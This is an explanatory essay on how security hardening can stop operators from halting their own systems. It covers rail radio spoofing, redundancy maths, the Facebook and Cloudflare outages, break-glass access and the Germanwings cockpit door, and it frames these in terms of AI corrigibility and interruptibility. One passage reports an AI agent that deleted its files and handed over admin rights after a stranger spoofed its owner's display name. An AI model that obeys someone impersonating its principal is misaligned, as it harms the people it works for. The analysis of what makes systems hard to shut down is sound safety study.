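# How hardening systems against attackers can also harden them against shutdown by their own operators

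## Why protection against attackers can block a legitimate stop

Hardening is any measure that keeps a system working, or keeps outsiders out of it, under attack. Examples include passwords, locked cabinets, backup servers, tamper-resistant casings, and control software that keeps running after someone cuts the network cable. A hardened system normally also has a legitimate operator, the person or body entitled to halt or change it, such as a plant manager, an airline, the company behind a website, or a government. Engineers design hardening to stop attackers, but it acts on signals, passwords, wires and copies. At that level, an attacker's attempt to switch a machine off can look exactly like the operator's, so a measure that blocks the attacker may also block the operator.

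The stop path is everything a stop order must pass through before it takes effect, including people, codes, networks, power and software. A break anywhere along it prevents the order from taking effect. A safe state is the condition in which a halted system does least harm. Switching off a table saw puts it in a safe state, but switching off an aircraft at cruising height does not. Interruptibility is the legitimate operator's ability to halt the system at any time, and it is a property of the whole arrangement, including staff and cables. Corrigibility is narrower. An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist when the people responsible for it correct it or shut it down. Researchers have studied formally what goals an agent would need for this to hold. A system can have either property without the other. An AI model that would do nothing to prevent its own shutdown is corrigible, but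 it is not interruptible if it runs on a server that nobody can reach. If the operator can unplug the machine, even a model that would resist if it could is interruptible, though it is not corrigible.

An ordinary escalator has all of these parts except the AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats it as the simplest case of stopping a machine. In an emergency, anyone nearby is a legitimate operator of the red button. The stop path runs from a rider's hand through the button and its wiring to the brake. The safe state is standing still, though an abrupt halt can throw people down the steps. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize the buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator had strangled a rider. Keeping quiet about the button was a crude hardening measure that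 made both malicious and necessary stops less likely.

### Four ways to lose a stop

Access controls can keep operators from stopping a system. The person who sees the danger may not have the code, the code may have expired, or the server that checks codes may have gone down with the rest of the system. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) gives a hospital example, in which passwords protect patients' records but hinder staff in an emergency. Perez imagines a case at home, in which an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account.

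Industrial engineers have known about this problem for years and have written rules to prevent it. The introduction to IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013), an international security standard for control systems, states that security measures should not have the potential to cause the loss of emergency procedures, and adds that ordinary office IT security, "as often deployed", does have that potential. ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an industry alliance's guide to the same family of standards, lists the operator's ability to view and manipulate the equipment among the "essential functions" that access control must not prevent. The US standards institute's guide to computers that run physical equipment, NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), likewise calls for strict access control that does not hamper the interaction between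 people and machines. These rules are not evidence of how often a login screen has actually kept someone from stopping equipment.

Spare copies can prevent a stop even when no one refuses the operator's order. A service that runs on five servers in five cities, and needs only one of them, survives the loss of four. The operator has to halt all five to stop it. If the order reaches only four, the service keeps running for its users.

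Engineers also build some machines to keep working without contact. Under the rules that ISAGCA summarises, essential functions must continue when the firewall around a group of control equipment closes and cuts it off. An operator inside the firewall can still use the controls, but a head office outside it cannot reach the plant, which keeps running. The same problem arises with any vehicle or program designed to keep running when an enemy jams its link, because the owner cannot use that link to stop it while the jamming lasts.

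Lastly, designers may leave the stop out altogether. Anyone who steals a stop command can use it as a weapon, and if the theft would do enough harm, having no such command may seem safest. Washington's unadvertised buttons are a milder form of this approach, and nuclear missiles that nobody can recall after launch are the extreme. Leaving out the stop is at least a deliberate decision. With passwords, copies and autonomy, losing the stop is more often a by-product, and the loss may go unnoticed until somebody needs the stop.

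### Failed stops and false stops

A failed stop is a legitimate stop order that does not take effect. A false stop is a halt caused by an attacker, a fault or a mistake. All four mechanisms above produce failed stops, and engineers usually accept this because they fear false stops.

Operators have reason to fear forged stop signals. At 11:23 on the night of 5 April 2026, the control centre of Taiwan's high-speed railway received an alarm that appeared to come from a handheld radio of its own maintenance department, and three trains made emergency stops. According to Shan (2026), *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail*, staff tried to question the sender, who gave contradictory answers and broke off contact. They then checked the company's handsets, found none missing, and went to the police. Prosecutors suspect a 23-year-old radio enthusiast of imitating the railway's radio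 settings. The alarm had the highest priority in that radio system, according to heise online's *Student stopped Taiwanese high-speed trains after hacking into radio system*, which reports that four trains were affected, with delays of 48 minutes. The company reports three trains and a return to normal service after twenty minutes. In Poland, unauthorised radio signals stopped 20 freight and passenger trains in August 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Poland’s Railways Halted by a Simple Radio Hack*.

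American trains have a similar vulnerability, described in CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency. A device at the rear of the train accepts brake commands by radio, and the protocol relies on a checksum, a number that shows whether a message was garbled but not who sent it. Anyone within range who has a computer-programmable radio could send a valid command that stops the train suddenly or perhaps makes the brakes fail. When CISA last revised the advisory, in September 2025, it knew of no public reports of such an attack, and the railroads' association was pursuing replacement equipment.

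The natural remedy is to check the sender more strictly. For any given method of checking, a stricter rule rejects more forged orders but also more genuine ones, such as those from an operator who has mistyped a code, is using an unregistered replacement handset, or holds a key that expired last week. A laxer rule lets more of both kinds through. A better method can reduce both kinds of error. For example, replacing a checksum with a cryptographic signature would shut out nearly all forgers and turn away rather few railway workers. A protocol with no real check on the sender can therefore be tightened a great deal before the trade-off becomes a serious problem. Some trade-off remains even with signatures, because they need keys and people lose keys.

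AI agents, programs in which a language model acts through software tools, can also be too lax. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed a display name to match the owner's. Corrigibility is defined as accepting correction from the people responsible for the system, so a corrigible agent must be able to tell who those people are as well as accept correction, and this agent could not.

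Hardening does not explain every stop that fails to happen. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes. A working stop button, marked with a sign, was beside them, but nobody pressed it, and the man died ten days later. By the definition above, this was not a failed stop, because nobody gave the order. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, kept 1,213 for analysis, and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked somebody with the authority to order it, while those involving physical harm or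 autonomous systems mostly lacked the technical means. Hardening can explain some of the missing technical means, but in many cases presumably nobody had built a stop in the first place.

### What spare copies cost the operator

Suppose a service runs as n copies, any one of which can keep it going. An attacker who targets a copy disables it with probability a. The operator's stop order reaches and halts a copy with probability s. Suppose for now that what happens to each copy is independent of what happens to the others.

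The service stops only if all n copies go down. An attacker who succeeds against each copy with probability a therefore stops the service with probability aⁿ, and an operator who succeeds against each copy with probability s stops it with probability sⁿ. The formula is the same whether or not the party is legitimate, because both need every copy to go down. Only the values of a and s differ. For example, an attacker might succeed against one copy in ten (a = 0.1), while an operator's orders get through 98 times in a hundred (s = 0.98).

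| Copies (n) | Attacker kills the service (aⁿ) | Operator stops the service (sⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.817 |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.668 |

Redundancy looks attractive at first because multiplying a small probability by itself shrinks it quickly, while a probability close to 1 falls slowly. With five copies, the attacker's chance of success is ten thousand times lower than with one, and about one in ten of the operator's attempts to stop the system fails. The chance of a failed stop, 1 − sⁿ, grows at first roughly as n(1 − s), so each new copy adds nearly two percentage points. Further copies soon do more harm than good. Going from five copies to twenty removes nearly all of the remaining attack risk, which was only one in a hundred thousand, but lowers the chance of a successful stop from 0.904 to 0.668. At 35 copies, the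 operator is more likely to fail than to succeed.

The operator could improve the chance of stopping all twenty copies by making each order more reliable, but to get back to 0.98, an order would have to miss a copy only once in a thousand times instead of once in fifty. The operator could also send the order again. If the second attempt has an independent 98 per cent chance of stopping each copy that missed the first, the chance of stopping all twenty rises from 0.668 to 0.992. This works only if misses are random and there is time to repeat the order. A copy that missed the order because it sits behind a dead network link, or because its list of authorised keys is out of date, will miss the repeat too.

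That last remark breaks the assumption of independence, which is weak on the attacker's side as well. Safety engineers use redundancy against accidents, which strike more or less at random. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, point out that a malicious agent can undermine this protection because the threat is targeted. If all twenty copies run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can use that flaw against every copy. If the chance of such a shared flaw is one in a hundred, the attacker's chance of killing the service never falls below 0.01, however many copies there are. Copies therefore often protect against an attacker far less than aⁿ suggests. The operator's loss may also be smaller than the table suggests when the misses happen together, as when one expired certificate blocks the order everywhere, but repeating the order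 does not fix those misses.

Engineers can also deliberately give up independence by making every copy obey a single central stop switch. The operator then needs only one order to get through instead of n, so the chance of a successful stop returns to s, or 0.98. But an attacker who captures the switch can also stop every copy at once. If the attacker captures it with probability b, the service goes down with probability b + (1 − b)aⁿ, which is never less than b. With five copies and b = 0.1, the result is 0.100009, so the extra copies add almost no protection. Even if b is only 0.001, the attacker is about a hundred times more likely to take down the service than with five independent copies. The service's protection therefore depends mostly on how well the engineers guard the switch. They can check the sender of each order more strictly, but that lowers s, so they again face a trade-off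 between failed and false stops, now at the switch. Using several stop channels that vote on each order can ease this trade-off.

### When off is not safe

Whether a designer should prefer to risk obeying a false stop order or rejecting a genuine one depends on what stopping the system does. Suppose a stop order of doubtful origin arrives. Let p be the probability that it is genuine, F the harm if a genuine order fails, and W the harm of a false stop. Acting on the order does less expected harm when pF is greater than (1 − p)W, or p is greater than W / (W + F). If a failed stop is ten times as bad as a false one, the operator's staff should act on any order with more than about a 9 per cent chance of being genuine, but if a false stop is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent.

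A high-speed train belongs near the low figure. A false stop delays passengers by most of an hour, while a failed one could mean a collision at 300 kilometres an hour. In Taiwan, the trains stopped before staff questioned the sender, which was surely the right order even though the alarm was forged. An aircraft in flight is at the other end. It cannot be shut down safely in the air, and a command that cut its engines would be a disaster whoever sent it. An operator can reasonably want it diverted to the nearest runway, which requires nearly everything on board to keep working for perhaps another hour.

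A fail-safe system goes to its safe state when something it depends on breaks down, so it stops if it loses power or signal. A fail-operational system keeps working through the fault because it has to keep operating to reach a safe state. The same defaults determine what happens when no order arrives. A fail-safe system halts, so failed stops are rare because almost any break in the stop path stops the machine anyway, but an attacker can also stop it just by cutting a wire. A fail-operational system keeps running, so an attacker who wants to stop it has to forge a convincing order or do real damage, and an operator with a broken radio cannot stop it.

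Many systems fall in between. Perez explains that a chemical plant controls heat, pressure and reactive material by running, and an abrupt halt may release them, so operators have to shut it down in a set order. Machinery standards likewise distinguish a stop that cuts the power immediately from one that brings the machine to a controlled halt first. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Perez objects that the Act doesn't specify what a safe state is, which is not obvious for a program that is halfway through a set of payments.

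The rule above treats p and W as independent, which is fair for accidents. Menon and Vidalis observe that with attackers, likelihood and consequence are not independent, since a bigger effect gives the attacker a stronger motive. A stop command that could bring down an airliner will attract more forgers than one that delays a train, so its high W also lowers its p. The high W and the lower p both push the designer towards ignoring doubtful orders, or towards having no such command.

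### The research on safety and security

Most of the scholarly work on this problem is found in research on how safety and security interact. Engineers use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against malice, and the two disciplines developed separately, with their own standards and methods. *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015) compares approaches to design and risk assessment that address both. Kolb and colleagues take from Kriaa and colleagues a list of four possible relations between safety and security. In conditional dependency, one requires the other; in mutual reinforcement, a measure for one also helps the other; in antagonism, they conflict; and in independence, they do not affect each other. A hardening measure that blocks a legitimate stop is one form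 of antagonism.

The standard example in this literature is a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. Safety engineers would draw the fire risk as a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the bad outcome and works down through AND and OR gates to simple failures. In this case, somebody is trapped if there is a fire AND the door is locked. Security engineers draw attack trees, which break down an intruder's steps in the same way. In a merged diagram, "door locked" feeds the fire branch directly and the burglary branch through a NOT gate, which represents the conflict in a form that a computer can process. The usual compromise is a lock that opens when the fire alarm sounds, but Kolb and colleagues mention that intruders get around it by setting off the alarm.

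Fault trees and attack trees calculate probabilities differently, which matters when weighing the need to stop a system against the risk of attack. Where several routes lead to the same result, a fault tree combines their probabilities, while an attack tree takes only the largest, since the attacker is assumed to choose the best route. In a 2021 survey of literature up to 2020, Kolb and colleagues examined fourteen modelling methods that combine safety and security. They found that none had introduced a new construct or measure for the interaction between the two, and concluded that the nature of the interaction is "still ill-understood". An engineer at that time therefore had no standard number for how much harder a given lock would make a system to stop.

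Menon and Vidalis provide a table of points in a system's life where security and safety engineering are likely to conflict, and several of these conflicts concern stopping the system. Security staff are often the ones who want to stop it. A common response to an attack is to turn the system off and restore a backup, or to quarantine the affected part for analysis. Safety engineers may object, because their systems rely on losing functions gradually, and a sudden shutdown or the removal of one part can leave the rest in a dangerous condition. In another row of the table, the positions are reversed. Security staff may let an attack run for a while to protect something more valuable or to learn about the attacker, while a safety engineer sees no benefit in letting harm continue.

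Menon and Vidalis propose defence in depth, meaning overlapping layers of protection, which the safety and security disciplines both already accept. If a conflict goes in favour of safety at one point, the designers add a security layer elsewhere to compensate, and vice versa. This is sensible as general advice, and the paper leaves a worked case study to future work. However, a new security layer may well sit on the stop path, adding one more thing that has to work before the operator's order can take effect.

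## Facebook's 2021 outage and emergency access in cloud systems

On 4 October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from one another and from the internet, taking Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger offline for about seven hours. No attacker was involved, but the company's hardening against intruders slowed the engineers who went to repair the damage. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice-president for infrastructure, acknowledged this in an account the company published the next day.

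### How the outage unfolded

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a backbone, a private network of tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable. Smaller facilities connect the backbone to the public internet. Engineers often take part of the backbone offline to repair a cable, add capacity or update a router, a machine that directs traffic. During one such job, a command meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity took down all its connections. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* reports that the outage began at about 11:39 a.m. US Eastern time.

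An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. The smaller facilities house name servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a machine. Other networks find these servers through routing announcements. Facebook had programmed each facility to withdraw its announcements if it lost contact with the data centres, since that normally means a bad connection. This is sensible when one facility loses contact, because the others can take over its traffic, but this time they all lost contact at once and each independently withdrew its announcements. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them to look up the addresses of Facebook's services.

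The engineers' usual remote access ran over the network that had just failed. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection for emergencies, was down too, and Janardhan doesn't explain why. Many internal diagnostic tools relied on the name servers and stopped working when those servers did. A source who had spoken to someone on the recovery effort told Krebs on Security (2021) that the faulty update had blocked staff, most of whom were working from home, from reversing it.

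The only remaining option was to go to the data centres in person. Janardhan writes that the data centres are hard to get into and that the routers inside are "difficult to modify even when you have physical access to them". The company needed extra time to activate the procedures that let people in and allowed them to work on the machines. The NZ Herald reports that office staff's digital badges stopped opening doors, that security engineers could not reach server areas to assess the outage, and that the company sent a small team to its data centre in Santa Clara, California, to try a manual reset. According to Data Center Dynamics, employees also could not use their security login, which ran on Facebook.

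Once the backbone was restored, the engineers had to bring services back gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have caused electrical problems or new crashes. Staff had learned how to restore the load gradually from exercises called storms, in which Facebook had rehearsed large failures for years, though none had simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

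### Testing Janardhan's judgement

Janardhan thought much better security every day was worth a slower recovery from "a hopefully rare event like this". The account includes no estimate of how many hours the hardening added to the recovery or how many intrusions it had prevented.

A rough calculation makes the judgement plausible. Communications of the ACM cites an estimate of $60 million for the company's losses, or some $8.6 million an hour. If locks and tamper resistance accounted for three of the seven hours, and an outage like this happens once in ten years, the hardening costs about $2.6 million a year in slower recovery. Even if the hardening accounted for all seven hours, it would cost only $6 million a year. A company that holds the private messages of billions of people could easily lose more than that from one break-in at a data centre. But the estimate leaves out everyone else's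 losses, and a company that weighs only its own will accept more delay than its users would. In many countries, people ordinarily send messages by WhatsApp, and the outage disrupted the lives of tens of millions of people. A mattress firm in Colorado lost a day of advertising in the middle of a week-long sale.

Another weakness of the judgement is that it treats the whole delay as a consequence of security, which accounts for only part of it. Locked buildings and tamper-resistant routers keep intruders out, but nobody is safer because a backup connection fails along with the main network or a badge reader stops working in an outage. Facebook could presumably have kept every lock and still recovered sooner if its emergency access had not depended on the systems it was meant to restore.

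Johnny Young, a former IBM cybersecurity specialist, told Communications of the ACM that, by Janardhan's account, a hacker inside the network could have taken all of it down with a single router command. Fred Cohen, a security researcher, said that no single act should have such consequences and called the company negligent. Hardening against outsiders had done nothing to prevent this unintended shutdown.

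The outage is limited evidence about stopping a machine, because Facebook's operators were locked out while trying to repair a failed system rather than halt a harmful one. Halting is often easier than repairing. Someone who cannot log in to a router may still be able to cut its power, though backup power complicates that. However, Facebook's name servers kept running while no engineer could send them a command, so a remote shutdown command would have failed just as the remote repairs did. A harmful program on such a machine would have kept running, although it could have reached very little with the network down.

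### Services that restart themselves

Facebook lost access by accident, but cloud companies also sell features designed to make a service or its data hard to remove.

The most common example is software that restarts programs when they stop. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, the operator specifies what should be running, such as five copies of a web server. A controller continually checks what is running against that specification and starts a new copy whenever there are too few. Engineers want this mainly because machines break, but it also defeats an attacker who crashes copies one at a time.

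Google applies the same idea to the files on its machines. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in Google's published engineering guidance, describes a system in which each machine keeps a checksum of every file and a central service compares the checksums with the expected values. The system repairs any difference, whether a cosmic ray flipped a bit, one program's update overwrote another program's file, or somebody changed a setting outside the normal tools. It may also remove malicious code planted by an intruder and leave a record of the change for investigators.

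The system replaces a copy that an operator stops by hand, just as it replaces one that an intruder stops. If the operator deletes the five web servers in Kubernetes, it starts five new ones. To stop the service, the operator has to set the declared number to zero or delete the declaration. If another tool rebuilds declarations from a master file, the operator must change that file first. The spare-copies formula in the previous section was based on the assumption that a service survives because the shutdown order misses a copy. Here the service can come back even when the order reaches every copy.

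Engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, met a version of this problem on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions that made a routine query return duplicate rows. The query produced a file that Cloudflare's software used to recognise automated visitors. The file normally had about 60 entries, but the duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed. The system made a new file every five minutes and sent it across the whole network. At first some files were good and some bad, so the network recovered and failed again, and the staff suspected an attack.

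At 14:24, about three hours after the trouble began, the engineers stopped the system from making and distributing new files, because another bad file could have followed any replacement within minutes. They then inserted an older, working version by hand and forced the main traffic software to restart. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30.

### Deletion protection and locked backups

Deletion protection is a setting that makes a cloud provider refuse requests to delete a database or a rented machine. It guards against typing errors, runaway scripts and intruders whose stolen passwords let them delete things but not change settings. An operator or intruder with full rights can turn the setting off and repeat the request within seconds. The setting usually blocks only deletion, so an operator may still be able to shut the machine down without deleting its data. Operators are more likely to have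 trouble if they hold only some of the permissions, or if their clean-up script skips protected items without a warning.

The provider can also make the mistake. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. This affected up to 615,000 people, some of whom could not see their balances for weeks. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* points out that copies in more than one region did not save the data, because the deletion reached them all. UniSuper could recover because it also kept backups elsewhere.

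Criminals deliberately cause the kind of loss that Google caused by accident. A ransomware gang, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, tries to destroy the backups first, and a stolen administrator's password may be all it needs. Locking the backups protects against this. In the strictest mode of Amazon's storage service, nobody, including the account's owner, can erase or overwrite a locked item before a set date or bring that date forward. A milder mode lets people with a special permission unlock items early, which is more convenient, but a thief who gains that permission can remove the lock too.

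A locked backup only stores data, so it cannot keep a service running. But it can prevent the operator from deleting data when necessary, such as personal records that the law requires the company to erase or a harmful program that somebody might later restore. The owner can either wait for the lock to expire or close the entire Amazon account and lose everything else in it.

A third way, which the operator has to prepare beforehand, is to encrypt the backup and later destroy the key. The locked copy stays in place but becomes unreadable. Joyner and colleagues consider this potentially efficient, provided that the operator has used separate keys for separate kinds of data. With one key for everything, erasing one customer's records means erasing everybody's. Encryption also makes the original attack possible again, since a thief who can destroy the key can ruin the backup. To address this,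 Amazon's key service makes a key unusable as soon as someone schedules it for deletion, then waits between seven and thirty days before destroying it. The operator can make the data unreadable at once, and the victim of a theft has at least a week to notice and cancel the deletion.

### Break-glass access

All of these remedies assume that the operator can still log in. Break-glass access is for emergencies when they can't. In *Design for Least Privilege*, another chapter of the Google guidance, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues define it as a mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely in an emergency. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass. One reason to have it is that a bad update can make the authorization system deny everyone access. Something similar happened in December 2020 at Google, whose login service rejects outdated data for security reasons. According to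 SecurityWeek, a bug in an automated tool that managed the service's resources led to authentication errors and a 47-minute outage at workplaces and schools around the world.

Emergency access that bypasses every security control would also be very useful to an intruder, so Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting it. Only the engineers responsible for keeping the service running should have it, and they should be able to use it only from "panic rooms", places with extra physical security. Google's normal policy is to give a computer no special trust for being inside the company's network, and they acknowledge that the emergency route goes back to trusting location, though with stronger physical security. Staff should monitor every use and test the mechanism regularly.

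A team might review the past week's break-glass events at its regular meeting, where colleagues who know the work can tell whether someone keeps opening things they don't need. Frequent use also suggests that the ordinary tools lack a function people need. But a log that shows an engineer opened an unrestricted session may not show what the engineer did in it, and a knowledgeable insider can evade many recording methods. Such review can discourage abuse and sometimes catch it, but it comes too late to block it. Requiring a second person's approval at the time of access is a stronger safeguard. Barrett and colleagues warn that this is of little value if the second person doesn't feel able to refuse, for instance when a manager is standing over the desk. It also requires two people to be reachable during the emergency.

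Joyner and colleagues address the fault that hurt Facebook most, which was that emergency access depended on the systems that had broken. They say emergency passwords and keys must not come from the usual login service and must last long enough to be used. Security engineers like credentials that expire quickly, because a stolen one soon becomes useless, but in a long outage a short expiry is a "time bomb" that locks out the people making repairs. Joyner and colleagues therefore accept longer lifetimes despite the added risk. Google also spreads self-contained racks of essential services across different places, so that in a global outage somebody should be able to reach each rack and work outwards from it.

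Google had learned some of this from an incident on 27 September 2012, which Adkins, Beyer and colleagues (2020) describe in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, the book to which both chapters belong. The company emailed thousands of employees that the wifi password on its commuter buses had changed. They all went to look it up in an internal password manager that its developers had built for a small group of administrators. The main copy of the service stopped responding. The system sent the traffic to the spare copy, which failed in the same way. The service had not failed in five years, so the engineer on call had never dealt with an outage of it. The engineer tried to restart it.

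Restarting the service required a smart card, and the cards were kept in safes. Engineers in Australia could not open their safe because the combination was stored in the password manager, which was down. A colleague in California had memorised the combination of another safe and fetched a card, but the service rejected it. The Australians then drilled into their safe, which took an hour, and got the same error from their own cards. After another hour, somebody realised that a green light on the card reader did not mean the card was inserted correctly. The service started once they turned the card over.

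It was reasonable to protect a store of passwords with a smart card and to keep cards in several offices. But the combination was kept in the wrong place, and a single practice restart would probably have exposed both that mistake and the confusion over the card.

### The lockouts of 2025 and 2026

Circular dependencies still occur. During the November 2025 outage, most of Cloudflare's customers could not log in to the dashboard where they control their sites, because the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was down. Customers who were already logged in could still use the dashboard. Prince reports that access came back at 13:10, but a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30. A customer who wanted to change or withdraw a service in those hours might well have had no way to do so.

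Cloudflare's network failed again on 5 December for about 25 minutes, affecting 28 per cent of the applications behind it. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's recovery plan, says that in both outages its security systems also kept its own staff from the tools they needed. The company defends the controls themselves, as Janardhan does, but unlike him it concluded that the emergency route needed rebuilding. Before the outages, only a handful of people could use that route, and it gave access to few tools. By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built backup authorization paths for 18 key services and made emergency access more widely available, and on 7 April more than 200 staff practised using it.

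Cloudflare's choice of wide break-glass access conflicts with Google's advice to limit it to very few people. Every additional person who can bypass the controls is another person an attacker can deceive or steal from. But if too few people have access, there may be nobody among them who is awake when it is needed. Cloudflare had just experienced this second problem, which no doubt influenced its choice. Regular drills only partly reduce the risk of wide access, because they prevent some mistakes but do little about theft.

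Three days after that drill, on 10 April 2026, users of Google Workspace, Google's suite of office software, could not sign in with security keys or other hardware-based credentials. The problem lasted nearly thirteen hours, according to Google's *Incident affecting Admin Console* (2026). Security keys are small physical devices that resist password theft far better than codes sent by text message, so the fault affected people who had taken more trouble than most to protect their accounts. An administrator with a key and no other way to sign in would have been unable to suspend a compromised user. Administrators cannot depend on reaching the provider for help either. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that some customers had difficulty even submitting a support request during Amazon's large outage of October 2025.

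Cloudflare's December failure began when engineers used a global kill switch, a command that turns a feature off everywhere, to disable an internal testing tool. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and doing so triggered an old bug that made the software return errors to visitors. The company has since begun releasing most configuration changes in stages and watching for faults, whereas previously they reached the network within seconds. Releasing a stop command in stages would catch errors early, but it would also delay the shutdown. Prince had listed more global kill switches among the improvements planned after the November failure.

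Joyner and colleagues suggest that engineers build the update system to work as fast as they could ever need, then hold it back with adjustable limits. In an emergency, the engineers would raise the limits and send the order by the route they use every day, so they would already know whether it works.

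## The reinforced cockpit door and Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, alone at the controls, flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit about ten minutes earlier and could not get back in. Airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors to keep out hijackers after the hijackings of 11 September 2001, and the reinforced door also kept out the captain.

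### Why airlines reinforced the door

Until 2001, a cockpit door mainly gave the pilots privacy, and flight attendants carried keys to it. Soon after the September 11 attacks, rules such as the FAA's *Flightcrew Compartment Access and Door Designs* (2001) let airlines strengthen their doors immediately, even where the changes departed from existing design standards. In November 2001, Congress required doors that nobody could force open from the cabin. Crews had to keep them locked in flight, and flight attendants could no longer hold a key.

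The FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) then set the permanent standard. Doors must withstand blows of 300 joules, 50% more than the highest grade in an existing US standard for secure doors, and stop grenade fragments and bullets from powerful handguns. US airlines had until April 2003 to install such doors.

The regulator recognized that taking away the keys could leave unconscious pilots out of reach, with potentially catastrophic results, so the rule also required an emergency way for flight attendants to enter the cockpit. One suggestion was that an attendant should sit in the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. The discussion of this suggestion in the rule covers a pilot falling ill, but not a pilot who intends harm.

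### How the A320 lock works

The *Final Report* (2016) on the crash by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, describes the aircraft's cockpit door lock. A keypad is mounted outside the door. A switch between the pilots' seats has three positions, UNLOCK, NORM and LOCK, and springs back to NORM when released. Someone who wants to enter types a routine code, which sounds a buzzer in the cockpit for one second. The pilots can check a camera view of the area outside and decide whether to open the door. A separate emergency code is for when the crew suspects that the pilots are incapacitated. It sounds the buzzer for 15 seconds, and whether the door opens depends on what the people inside do.

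| Action inside the cockpit | After the routine code | After the emergency code |
|---|---|---|
| None | Door stays locked | Door unlocks after 15 seconds, for 5 seconds |
| Switch to UNLOCK | Door unlocks | Door unlocks |
| Switch to LOCK | Door stays locked; keypad dead for 5 minutes | Door stays locked; keypad dead for 5 minutes |

A pilot can select LOCK at any time, even if no one has asked to come in, and each new selection starts another five-minute lockout. Airlines can set the timings. AirlineRatings' *Do we need a new cockpit door design for pilot and passenger?* quotes an A320 manual that gives a range of 5 to 20 minutes for the lockout. If the lock loses power, the door unlocks.

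The emergency code is a kind of break-glass access that someone inside the cockpit can veto. The designers allowed the veto because a hijacker might get hold of the code. According to The Independent, they had in mind an attacker who threatens to hurt a flight attendant for refusing to enter the code. Vernon Grose, a former US accident investigator, gives the same explanation in Popular Science's *How An Airbus Cockpit Locking Mechanism Works*. The lockout expires in case the pilots later become incapacitated. In effect, the lock tests whether anyone in the cockpit is conscious and objects, and the designers presumed that a pilot who objected would have a good reason.

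### What happened on Flight 9525

The aircraft was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf and had just reached its cruising altitude of 38,000 feet. At 9:30:24 UTC, the captain left the cockpit. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot changed the autopilot's altitude setting from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest available, and the aircraft began to descend. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the co-pilot had also selected 100 feet several times while the captain was away. Those selections did not affect the flight path, and the BEA thinks they may have been a rehearsal.

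The buzzer sounded once, for one second, at 9:34:31. Over the next five minutes the cockpit voice recorder picked up four calls on the cabin interphone, knocking, and a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened. At 9:39:30 it began to pick up what sounded like violent blows on the door. Air traffic controllers called the aircraft eleven times, and the French air defence system called it three times. The co-pilot answered nobody, though the recorder picked up breathing until seconds before the impact at 9:41:06.

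The BEA concludes that the co-pilot kept the door locked, but the recording doesn't show exactly how. Investigators flew a similar A320 to learn what the switch sounds like, but could not positively identify the sound on the recording from Flight 9525. The single short buzz on the recording was most probably a routine request to enter, which the co-pilot could refuse by doing nothing. The recorder did not pick up the long buzz of an emergency request. Either nobody entered the emergency code, or the co-pilot selected LOCK after the first buzz, which disabled the keypad. A lockout started then would have expired about a minute and a half before the impact unless the co-pilot renewed it.

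### Inside, outside and in command

The lock protected whoever was inside the cockpit, whether or not they were entitled to control the aircraft. This normally protects the right people, because pilots sit inside and hijackers start outside. An FAA circular on these doors defines intrusion resistance as the ability to resist forced entry by someone the pilot in command has not authorised, but on Flight 9525 the pilot in command was the one locked out. The hardened door blocked the way to stop the descent, since everyone who wanted to stop it, from the captain to the air traffic controllers, was outside the cockpit.

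*Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525*, a July 2015 report by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), acknowledges that regulators had "not fully considered" a threat from inside the cockpit when they wrote the door rules. There had been warnings, such as the 1994 crash of a Royal Air Maroc flight, whose captain deliberately flew it into the ground, killing 44 people. According to the BEA, regulators considered terrorism a greater danger than pilot suicide.

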